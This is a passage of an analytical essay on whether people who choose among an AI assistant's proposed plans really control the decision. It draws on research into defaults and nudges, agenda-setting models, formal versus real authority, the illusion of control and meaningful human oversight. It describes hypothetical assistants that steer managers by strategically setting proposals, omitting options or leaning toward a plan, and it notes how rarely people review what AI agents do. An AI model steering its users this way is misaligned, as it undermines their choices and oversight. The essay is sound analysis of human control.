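Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, and people may put that off, especially when it means thinking about their own death. They may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, the default may be the *reference point* against which people measure gains and losses. People usually give more weight to losses than to equal gains, so they care more about what they would give up by leaving the default than about what they would get instead.

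Keeping a default is not always a mistake. An employee who knows little about pensions and trusts her employer has a good reason to treat the default pension as advice. But she would have had the same reason to keep a different default, so the employer determines which pension she gets.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. When the outcome was a yes or a no, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. Across all outcomes, including others such as amounts of money, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which measures the size of the effect relative to how much people vary. But the results varied a great deal. The default clearly worked in 46 cases, had no clear effect in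 10, and backfired in two.

To find out why, two trained raters read the studies and judged how far each default would have suggested a recommendation, looked like the status quo, or saved people effort. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to be recommendations or the status quo. Saving effort made no clear difference, but few of the studies varied it much, whereas governments do. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Effort may therefore matter more outside research than it did in these studies.

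In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. A default marked as recommended should therefore work well on someone who glances at a coding agent's question while busy with other work, but not on the manager with an afternoon to compare three plans.

People can also undo a default later. Automatic enrolment gets many more employees to join a workplace pension, but Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?* that employees often changed jobs and withdrew their savings when they left, and that many opted out of automatic increases in their contributions. They estimate that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. By that reasoning, an AI system's default should matter most for decisions that people make once and can't easily reverse,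 such as closing a depot.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in choice architecture that steers people without forbidding anything. Researchers disagree about whether nudges in general have much effect. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, after a small correction to their first figure. Defaults had the largest effect, at 0.62.

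The main worry about such averages is publication bias. If researchers and journals tend to publish studies of nudges that worked and not of those that failed, the published average will be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using statistical models that estimate how many failures are missing. The average dropped from 0.43 to 0.04 overall, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. For this group, it was unclear from the data whether the true average was zero.

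*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used other corrections and also found average effects close to zero. It made an exception for defaults, based on earlier work by Jachimowicz and colleagues rather than a new analysis. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, studies with *larger* effects were missing, but they warn that the check is unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

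Trials by government "nudge units" can help avoid the problem because outsiders have had access to the full record, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. In 126 government trials, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

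Some critics reject averaging the effects of nudges. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The largest came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The smallest came from an online survey in which moving vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu made people less likely to choose them, as the researchers had expected. An average of those two effects is uninformative about any particular nudge. Simmons and colleagues also find it implausible that defaults have no effect on who becomes an organ donor, and they suspect that researchers no longer publish effects that everyone already believes in.

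A more recent reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), traces the near-zero averages to the models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that the failures went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had a small positive effect and a few had a large one, so the data can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Replication Index adds that, even in the critics' own models, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the average of the positive values in any spread-out set of numbers is positive. It shows that some nudges have substantial effects, but not how common they are.

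It is reasonable to believe, then, that defaults often change what people end up with, sometimes by a great deal, and that nobody can use the average effect to predict the size of the effect in a new setting. The evidence is much weaker for nudges that only describe the options, such as a "recommended" label. The claim that a label on an AI's list must have settled the manager's choice needs evidence from that kind of list.

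### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The argument from agenda power doesn't depend on these numbers. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which one party makes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. Political scientists call it the *setter model* because the proposer sets the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind places like Oregon, where school boards proposed budgets, local voters approved or rejected them, and a formula set the budget if voters kept rejecting the proposals.

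Suppose the manager must decide what share of deliveries to give an outside carrier. She thinks 50% is best, and she likes a plan less the further it is from 50% in either direction. If she rejects the assistant's plan, the share stays at 20%. The carrier supplies the assistant and designed it to get the share as close as possible to the 90% the carrier wants.

Her fallback of 20% is 30 points from her ideal, so she will accept any plan within 30 points of that ideal, from 20% to 80%. She would refuse 90%, which is 40 points away, and leave things as they are. So the assistant proposes 80%, and she agrees. (At exactly 80% she is indifferent and, in the model, says yes. She would prefer 79% to her fallback.) She knew the facts, was free to refuse and made the right decision given the proposal, but the result is much closer to the carrier's ideal than to hers.

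The manager's power to refuse is worth only as much as her fallback. The table shows what the assistant would propose to her if the present share were different.

| Share if she refuses | Shares she would accept | What the assistant proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% to 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% |
| 50% | Only 50% | 50% |

The carrier gets everything it wants if the fallback is 10%, but has no power over her if the fallback is 50%. The same applies to less clear-cut decisions. A manager who must send head office a plan by five o'clock and has none of her own will accept almost anything sensible, but if she already has a decent plan, she will accept only a better one.

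Most AI assistants offer more than one option. Suppose this one offers 70%, 75% and 80%. The manager picks 70%, the closest to her ideal, and is better off than she was with the single proposal, but even that is well above the share she wanted. Any manager with an ideal between 45% and 72.5% would also pick 70% from this menu. Managers in that range could disagree sharply about outsourcing and each choose the plan for her own reasons, but their judgment would make no difference to the result.

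The carrier also has no reason to be so generous. If the assistant offered 80%, 90% and 95%, she would pick 80%, just as she would if it were the only plan offered, and she might well feel that she had bargained it down. Extra options help her only if at least one is closer to what she wants than the plan she would have accepted on its own.

The proposer has an advantage in the model partly because the manager can't suggest a plan of her own. If she could reply "make it 50%", the carrier's advantage would disappear, provided she knew that 50% was possible and roughly what it would cost. She would often ask the assistant for that information.

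Second, the assistant can predict exactly how high a share she will accept. Suppose instead that her ideal is equally likely to be 40% or 50%, and the assistant can't tell which. If it is 40%, she would accept at most 60%. A proposal of 80% would then succeed half the time and otherwise leave the share at 20%, for an average of 50%. A proposal of 60% would always succeed, so the assistant does better with the lower proposal, and her privacy protects her. An assistant that has worked with her for months could estimate her limit much more accurately and propose a share close to it.

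### Agendas and missing options

When several people decide together, the order in which they vote on the options can determine the result, even if every option gets a vote. Suppose three directors must choose between the carrier, the depot closure and the delivery charge. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the depot closure, then the charge, then the carrier. The third prefers the charge, then the carrier, then the depot closure. In head-to-head votes, the carrier beats the depot closure, the depot closure beats the charge, and the charge beats the carrier, each by two to one. If the directors vote on two plans first and then put the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

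Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried something similar on their flying club when it had to decide which aircraft to buy. They arranged the votes so that the club would probably choose the fleet the two of them preferred, and it did. In a 1978 paper, they described laboratory committees in which they varied the agenda and paid members according to the outcome, so that they knew what each member wanted. The agenda often determined which option won, but it did not give them complete control.

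A single manager with a settled ranking has no such cycle, but a series of questions can still lead her away from the plan she would like best. Suppose the assistant first asks whether to keep both depots. She says yes, because most ways of closing one would annoy customers. Her answer rules out her favorite plan, an unusual one that would close the smaller depot and run its vans from a rented yard. Coding agents that ask several multiple-choice questions before writing a plan can lead users away from their preferred option in the same way, unless users look ahead or go back.

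The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz went further in 1962, arguing that a group may have more power if it can prevent a dispute by keeping threatening subjects off the agenda. Researchers at the time often measured power by who won open disputes, but nobody votes on subjects kept off the agenda, so no record shows that anyone lost. In the manager's case, the plan to reduce returned goods never reached her. A log of her decision would show three plans, a careful comparison and no disagreement.

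The way an AI system defines a problem can narrow the options before the system lists any. Ji cites systems that turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. People can then ask what they would have to change to get a better score, and some designers try to make sure they get an answer. But Ji notes that this help comes only after someone has decided what the score measures.

One objection is that every list leaves out almost everything, and somebody has to write it, so an omission can't by itself be an exercise of power. It matters what the manager would have done with the missing returns plan. If she would have rejected it within a minute, the assistant saved her that minute, but if she would have chosen it, leaving it out changed the outcome as surely as a veto would have. She can't tell which of these happened from the list alone.

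### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the manager studies each proposal and knows what it is worth to her, but real managers often don't have time to do this. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed their situation in a 1997 model that made "formal authority" and "real authority" standard terms in economics.

A *principal*, such as a boss, has formal authority over which project goes ahead. An *agent*, such as an employee, can make a proposal. There are several possible projects, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, which depends on how much attention she pays. The agent finds out with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

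- With probability *E*, the principal is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever the agent says.
- With probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, only the agent is informed, and he proposes his own favourite.
- With probability (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*), neither is informed, and nothing goes ahead.

In the second case, the principal has to decide whether to approve a project she can't assess. Suppose her own favourite would be worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. She gets nothing if she rejects the proposal and an average of α*B* if she approves it, so she approves whenever α is above zero. This is reasonable even when α is low, because a poor match with her interests is still better than no project.

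If a bad proposal could do real damage, she should be stricter. Suppose she gains *B* from approving a proposal with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*. On average she gains only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must exceed *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, she should approve only proposals that are more than 75% likely to be good. But once a proposer passes that test, she approves everything it sends until she learns something new.

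Now suppose the agent is an AI system that finds the relevant facts 90% of the time, and the manager's attention falls from 0.6 to 0.1, perhaps because she has six times as many decisions to make.

| | Attention of 0.6 | Attention of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the project on her own information | 60% | 10% |
| She approves the AI's proposal without being able to assess it | 36% | 81% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 4% | 9% |

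Her formal authority is the same in both columns. No project goes ahead without her signature, and she may refuse any of them. But among the projects that go ahead, the share she picked herself falls from about 63% to 11%, a change that would not appear in an organisation chart or a log of approvals.

In the model, her attention might also fall even if she is conscientious. She gets *B* if she looks into a case herself and α*eB* on average if she leaves it to the AI, so her gain from looking is *B*(1 − α*e*). If α is 0.8, that gain is 60% of *B* when the AI is informed half the time, but only 28% when it is informed 90% of the time. A better assistant therefore gives her a sound reason to check less, which moves more of the real authority to the assistant.

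Aghion and Tirole point out that human employees who expect the boss to overrule them stop looking for good projects, so a boss may do well not to interfere. The prospect of being overruled presumably doesn't make software search less, so one of the traditional arguments for leaving the proposer alone doesn't apply to it.

The companies that build advanced AI systems have moved some way in this direction, though people there still make decisions such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' own reports that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These percentages don't measure *E* in the model, because someone can ignore routine activity and still study a release decision closely, and the monitors are supposed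 to pick out the transcripts that most need reading. But AI agents also filter and summarise the results of safety tests, so even an attentive executive may be choosing on the basis of what the agents passed on. Companies also have a strong incentive to review less. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people.

### When the proposer has no aims of its own

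Both models assume that the proposer and the chooser want different things. If the carrier's assistant shared the manager's ideal of 50%, it would propose 50% whatever her fallback was. The equivalent in the other model is to set α to 1, so that the AI's favourite project is also hers. Then, when her attention falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the average value of the outcome drops only from 96% to 91% of *B*, entirely because nobody is informed in a few more cases. With an α of 0.3, it drops from 71% to 34%.

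An assistant that shares the manager's aims therefore changes the outcome very little, even if it makes nearly all the decisions. She has lost almost nothing if she wants low delivery costs and satisfied customers, but a good deal if she cares about making the decisions herself or if head office pays her to exercise judgment. She also has to know that the assistant's aims match hers, which is hard to check when she no longer follows the decisions closely.

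An AI system may fail to serve the chooser's interests without anyone intending it. A system has a *lean* if it favours an option because of how it was trained or because someone set it to do so. An assistant might suggest closing depots too often because it was trained on many reports about depot closures. Nobody gains from this, so it is odd to call it power, but it changes what managers do.

An unplanned lean of this sort would usually have less effect than scheming. An assistant that leaned towards 90% would propose 90%, and the manager would turn it down. A proposer would have to anticipate her answer to arrive at 80%. But nobody has to design a system to do that. If developers reward a system whenever users accept its proposals, it could learn to stop just short of what users would refuse.

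### Many choosers and one model

Human advisers have leanings too. One consultant likes closing depots and another likes raising prices, so across a thousand companies their leanings partly cancel out. If the managers of all thousand companies consult the same AI model, its leanings push them all in the same direction.

A model's influence on each user can be too small for the user to care about. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 earlier meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.063 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. They note that effects of this size can still matter greatly across a whole population. Suppose a model makes each user 2 percentage points more likely to choose the option it favours. This would change about 20,000 of every million decisions, even though each user could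 truthfully say that it probably made no difference to hers.

Sharing an AI model also weakens the protections a single chooser has. In the setter model, the manager's best defence is a good alternative to the proposal, and a second opinion is an easy way to get one. But a second assistant built on the same AI model is likely to favour the same plans as the first and leave out the same ones. If neither assistant ever suggests reducing returns, few companies will try it, and later managers and AI models will have few successes to learn from.

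When a thousand firms use the same model, their managers keep formal authority because each can refuse the options it gives them. But the company that trains the model may have real authority in all thousand firms at once, which no consultant or civil servant has had over so many unrelated organisations. A bias the firms share is easier to find than a thousand separate ones, because a researcher can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers. The company can also correct that bias for everyone with a single update, or introduce a new one the same way.

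## The case that choosing among offered options is real control

The third view is that the manager was right to write "I decided". She set the goal, compared three plans and picked one, and she could have turned them all down. On this view, it makes no difference that a machine drafted the plans.

Defenders of this view can start with the psychology of control, because one of that field's most famous findings has held up badly.

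### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, argued that people become too confident in games of chance when these share features with games of skill, such as choice, competition and familiarity. She defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her best-known experiment. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card picturing a football player. Of the 53 buyers, 27 picked their own card and 26 took the card they were handed. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card asked for an average of $8.67, and the others asked for an average of $1.96.

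If choosing has this effect, an AI company could make its users overconfident just by giving them a list to choose from. But a high asking price doesn't show that someone expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people may have picked a player they liked, or may have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win. A 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), also reported four attempts to repeat the result, all unsuccessful.

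A subtler problem is that some people believe identical options differ. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and a quarter of people wrongly think the middle box has a 60% chance of holding it. Everyone else correctly gives each box a one-in-three chance. If people choose their own box, the believers all take the middle one, and people rate their own box's chance at 40% on average. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, most believers get a box they think is poor, and the average is 33%. The choosers look more confident as a group, but choosing has not changed anyone's belief.

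Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, people either chose or were given dice numbers, colours on a roulette wheel, or chocolates that looked alike. The choosers did not feel more likely to win, bet more money, or expect to enjoy their chocolate more than the others. The tenth experiment tested whether bets could reveal a difference. When six numbers each had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents out of 50. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosers could pick a better number and so had good reason to be more confident. They bet an average of 25 cents, compared with 20 for non-choosers.

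The researchers finally found a difference when they asked people to give each box in a prize draw a percentage chance of winning. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box 35.6% on average, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. The last two experiments tested whether choosing had caused this by asking some people for their percentages before they had a box. Between a quarter and a third of them already rated the boxes unequally. People who had chosen a box rated their favourite no higher than people who did not yet have one rated theirs.

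In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The share who rated the boxes unequally was 20.7% before anyone had a box, 22.0% after choosing one and 22.2% after receiving one. People who believed in things like horoscopes and unlucky numbers were more likely to rate them unequally.

Clark and Wohl suspect that few people hold the view that Klusowski and colleagues have refuted. A lottery player who picks her children's birthdays already thinks those numbers are special, and choosing lets her act on that belief. The same could happen when someone chooses from an AI's list. If the manager has always thought that small depots waste money, she may be overconfident in the depot plan, but the list did not cause her overconfidence.

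### Why people still bet more on what they chose

Other experiments have found that people take bigger risks when they choose what to bet on. In *Illusion of Control*, Schütze, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) offered 420 students up to ten lottery tickets at €4 each, and paid one student in ten for real. A die roll determined, with even odds, whether all of a student's tickets paid €9 each or nothing. Students bought an average of 4.29 tickets when they chose the three winning numbers themselves and 3.22 when the experimenter chose them. In three further experiments of 55 to 74 people each, participants staked 13% to 15% more on cues they had chosen than on cues assigned at random.

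One likely reason for the conflict is that people bet for reasons other than thinking they will win. Schütze and colleagues found that the effect of choosing varied with personality, and they attribute the effect to preferences or emotions more than to a belief in control. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people gave up money to make a decision themselves rather than delegate it, and that how good they thought they were at the task did not fully explain this. If people enjoy making a choice, they may also enjoy betting more on it.

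Two smaller studies also found that risk taking and feelings of control can change independently. *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game* (Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens, 2009), an experiment with 100 people, found that choosing a gamble increased the illusion of control, contrary to Klusowski and colleagues, but did not make people take more risks. Handling the gambling device made them take more risks, but the illusion of control did not explain this effect. *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026) reports that a delay between an action and its outcome made people more cautious without changing their sense of agency.

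This can't be the whole explanation, because Klusowski and colleagues measured bets too. Each of their participants made a single small bet online and either chose or didn't. In the three experiments with cues, the same people played many rounds, choosing in some and not in others, so they could notice the contrast and develop favourites. Someone with a favourite will bet more when she is free to pick it, which is the problem of prior beliefs again. Schütze and colleagues' students bet only once, but they played for larger sums and watched someone throw a real die. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiments were not designed to separate them.

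All this research is about whether people expect to succeed, not whether they believe a decision came from their own judgment. The manager could estimate the savings from closing the depot to the nearest pound and still be wrong to think she chose that option for her reasons rather than because of its label. The shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings could be wrong about why they liked them without overrating them. Klusowski and colleagues therefore give good grounds to doubt that a list of options makes people overconfident, but their results do not affect the findings on choice blindness and forced cards.

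Their participants also knew, or could easily work out, that the options were equivalent. An AI system can offer three plans that look different but would have much the same results, and the chooser will notice this only if she has the knowledge and time to compare what each plan would do.

### What the feeling of control responds to

The feeling of control may also be more accurate than the magic tricks suggest. In *Rational choices elicit stronger sense of agency in brain and behavior*, Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues (2025) had 53 people play 240 rounds of a computer game. In each round, two coloured balls fell from a jar into a box, and the participant chose one. Each colour was worth 1 to 4 points, and participants learned these values as they played. Whichever ball they chose, they won its points half the time and nothing the other half. They then rated their control over the outcome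 on a scale from "no control" to "complete control".

Ratings were about 9% of the scale higher when the balls had different colours than when they were identical. This is sensible, because picking a 4-point ball over a 1-point ball changed what the participant could win, though not the chance of winning it, while picking between identical balls changed nothing. By the same standard, the manager should feel more in control when her three plans really differ than when they are versions of one plan.

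When participants won, they also reported more control if they had chosen the more valuable ball, again by about 9% of the scale. Much of this gap seems to have come from the size of the prize, since better choices won more points. Among wins of 2 points, participants reported similar control after good and bad choices, and among wins of 3 points the gap was only about 3%. Participants gave their ratings after learning whether they had won, and people tend to claim more control over good outcomes, even lucky ones. Similarly, a manager who closes a depot and sees it go well may remember her decision as more deliberate than it was.

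Some rounds also tested the effect of missing options. Participants saw a closed black box between the jar and the balls, and knew it might have caught one or two balls that they could never choose. Before they found out what was in the box, they reported slightly less control in these rounds, by about 1% of the scale. So people take only a little account of options that someone may have kept from them, even with the box in plain view. The manager had no such sign that the assistant had dropped its plan to reduce returned goods.

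Choices that make no difference also affect the feeling of control. *Social Agency as a continuum* reports that intentional binding became stronger when Barlas and Obhi gave people more keys to choose from, although every key led to the same outcome. Binding is a doubtful measure of agency, so this result doesn't overturn the one from the jar game. The two results suggest that people's sense of control depends partly on how much their choice matters and partly on having keys to choose from.

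### Options that someone else arranged

The philosophical part of the defence starts from the fact that somebody always arranges the options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrate this with a school cafeteria. The food has to go in some order, and children take more of whatever comes first, so the person who runs the cafeteria will influence what they eat whether she means to or not. If such influence were enough to take a decision away from someone, nobody would ever have decided anything. Even if the manager had written the plans herself, she would have chosen among arranged options, because she would have thought of some before others.

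This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that choice architecture by itself rules out control, but it doesn't show that all arrangements leave the chooser with equal control. The assistant had to list the plans in some order, but it didn't have to label one "recommended", and it could have included the plans it had dropped. A cafeteria that puts the fruit first differs from one that hides the cakes. Thaler and Sunstein ask that people be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. For the manager, that means being able to refuse the plans without much trouble and having an acceptable alternative.

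Another objection to the manager's claim is that she had no real alternatives. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it. Black would prefer not to intervene, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would have been if Black had not been there.

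Suppose the assistant would have kept rewriting its plans until the manager agreed to close the depot, but she chose to close it at once because she knew the building was half empty. Her judgment did not affect whether the depot closed, but she still closed it for her own reasons, and her staff could fairly hold her to account.

Philosophers have argued about such cases ever since. Robert Kane and David Widerker asked how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees his decision, people who think responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones could still have decided differently before Black stepped in.

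Even if Frankfurt is right, his example works only because Black does nothing. The assistant, however, filters, writes and labels the plans before the manager reads them. Frankfurt's argument therefore counters the objection that she had only three plans to choose from, but not the suspicion that the label made her pick one.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea in a way that helps with this suspicion. They distinguish having alternatives from *guidance control*, which a person has when her action comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The manager had guidance control if she would have picked another plan after learning that the smaller depot served her most profitable customers, but not if she would have taken the labelled plan whatever she learned about the depots.

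To have guidance control, a person needs enough knowledge and time to consider the relevant reasons, but she doesn't need a good fallback, so she may not get what she wants. For example, a manager might agree to send 80% of deliveries to an outside carrier because the only alternative is 20%. She is responding to reasons and is responsible for the agreement, even though the carrier gets most of what it wanted.

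### Making an option one's own

People often adopt words and plans that someone else wrote. A couple may marry with centuries-old vows, and we still regard the promises as theirs. Some philosophers explain this by *reflective endorsement*, meaning that a person makes a desire or decision her own when she considers it and stands by it. Frankfurt gave a version of this account in 1971, and Gerald Dworkin made a similar capacity for reflection central to personal autonomy. On this view, it matters little where the idea came from. The depot plan becomes the manager's own if she thinks it over and still wants it, just as it would if she had read about it in a trade magazine.

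The experiments on choice blindness are a problem for this account. Some people in the moral survey seemed to endorse opinions that the researchers had secretly reversed. If the manager reflects only by thinking up reasons for whatever she has just clicked, she will endorse any of the three plans.

John Christman proposed a version in which a desire's history also matters. Roughly, a desire is a person's own only if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it. Suppose the manager learns that the assistant leans towards closing depots because of how it was trained. If she rechecks the figures and still prefers the closure, how she arrived at that preference no longer matters much. If she feels she was steered and wants to start over, her earlier endorsement was weak evidence that the plan was hers.

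This test is demanding because she needs to know something about the assistant's lean and have time to reconsider. It also doesn't cover the returns plan. Even if she fully understands why the assistant recommended the closure and stands by it as the best of three, she might have preferred a fourth plan she never saw.

### The comparison with staff proposals

The practical argument for the third view is that important people have always made decisions by choosing among options prepared by others. A chief executive rarely drafts her own plans. Her staff write them, and she asks questions, sends some back and approves one. If that counts as deciding, then the manager who chose among the AI's options seems to have decided too.

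Choosing among offered options is also efficient, because judging a plan often takes much less effort than producing one. Someone who could never work out a delivery schedule for 40 vans can see at a glance that a proposed schedule sends two of them to the same street. A chooser who leaves the drafting to someone else can spend her limited attention where her judgment counts.

A simple calculation shows how much a manager can gain by choosing among plans and what that gain depends on. Suppose each plan's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The table gives the average value of the plan she ends up with.

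| Plans offered | She can tell which plan is best | She picks at random | She can tell which is best, but no plan is worth more than 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 54 |

Asking for more plans helps her only if she can judge them, and then it helps a good deal at first and less later on. The last column covers an assistant that leaves out the plans she would value most. An expert judge choosing among three plans from that assistant does worse on average than someone who takes one random plan from the full range.

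Judging the options can also be hard. The manager can check within minutes whether the assistant added up the rent correctly, but she may need a year of results, or a colleague who knows the customers, to judge whether they will put up with slower deliveries.

The manager also has more influence if she can go back and forth with the assistant than if she chooses only once. Dog breeders have produced both greyhounds and dachshunds just by choosing which dogs to breed in each generation. If the manager picks one of three versions in each of five rounds, and every new set builds on her last choice, she can reach any of 243 final plans. She can steer even faster by saying what is wrong with a plan, because "keep both depots" rules out every plan that closes one.

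Executives have long known that their staff can steer them. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, joked that officials would ask a policymaker to choose between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. A president can spot the trick because he knows what the officials want and can tell that present policy is the only serious option. A manager who knows little about logistics might not notice the same trick in a list of delivery plans.

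President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 shows the staff arrangement at its best. At first, discussion of how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba concentrated on air strikes. Over the next few days his advisers also worked out the case for a naval blockade. They split into groups, wrote up the rival plans and criticised each other's papers. Kennedy announced the blockade six days after learning of the missiles. He had time to choose because the Soviet government did not yet know what he had found out. His advisers disagreed and could expose weaknesses in each other's proposals. He could also turn down any one plan because others were ready.

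A manager with one AI assistant and an afternoon to decide has less of all three. She gets her plans, and usually the arguments against them, from the same system. Unlike an executive who has worked with her finance director for years, she may not know which kinds of plan it tends to favor. The fact that people credit executives with their decisions also does not prove that the executives controlled them. A company needs someone to answer for a closure, and it will name the person who signed even if she approved the only plan she was given.

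## The case that control depends on the conditions of the choice

President Kennedy and the furniture manager both picked from plans that other people or machines had written, but Kennedy had days to think, advisers who disagreed and several workable alternatives. The fourth view holds that control depends on conditions like these, not on the mere fact of picking from a list. On this view, whether the manager decided depends on what she knew, what she could do about it and what she had to choose from.

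### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to spell out such conditions grew out of a debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments, worried about weapons that select their own targets, demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without agreeing on what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that they hoped would also suit other machines, such as self-driving cars. They argue that a human in the loop can still lack control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information to control anything. Another operator may have a large influence on events but misjudge what the machine can do.

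Their definition has two conditions, which extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control from a person to a person and a machine together. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because it detected the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

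The manager's assistant could have the same fault. Suppose it recommends closing the smaller depot because it learned from many reports about depot closures, and closing this one happens to be a good idea. It would have recommended the same plan even if the depot had served her best customers. To find out whether the assistant tracks her reasons, she would have to change the facts or her priorities and see whether the recommendation changes.

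The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who can understand its abilities and likely effects, and who realises that others may hold them responsible for those effects. This person may have acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

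Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The engineers who built the assistant might know that it is bad at predicting how customers react to slow deliveries, but assume that managers will check. The manager might fully accept responsibility for the closure but believe that the assistant has already accounted for customers' reactions. In that case, no one person both understands the assistant's weakness and accepts responsibility for the closure.

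Neither condition requires that the control belong to the chooser. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a lawmaker, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. The carrier, for example, designed its assistant to win as large a share of the manager's deliveries as she would tolerate. The assistant responds closely to the carrier's reasons, and its proposals can be traced to people at the carrier who know exactly what it does. The system is under human control, but not the manager's. For her to say "I decided", the plan has to respond to her reasons and she herself has to understand it.

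Knowing who made the selection doesn't settle who is responsible either. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the threat to the captain, who set up the choice, and not to Jim. Similarly, if head office orders the manager to close one of her two depots, she picks which one, but head office is responsible for the fact that one must close.

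### Four conditions for approving a plan

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual who oversees an AI system and is supposed to prevent harm. They argue that meeting four conditions is necessary and sufficient for this person to be effective. Suppose the assistant has drawn up a detailed plan to end the smaller depot's lease in March, move its vans and stop next-day delivery in two towns, and asks the manager to approve it before sending any notices.

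| Condition | What it requires | The manager meets it if | She fails it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to what happens | Her refusal stops the notices | The landlord has already received notice |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what she can do about it | She knows which customers the depot serves and that she can ask for changes | She sees only a summary of the savings |
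| Self-control | She can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out | She is alert and able to concentrate | She is too exhausted to keep her mind on the plan |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do what her role requires | She wants lower costs without ruining the service | She cares only about a bonus for this year's savings |

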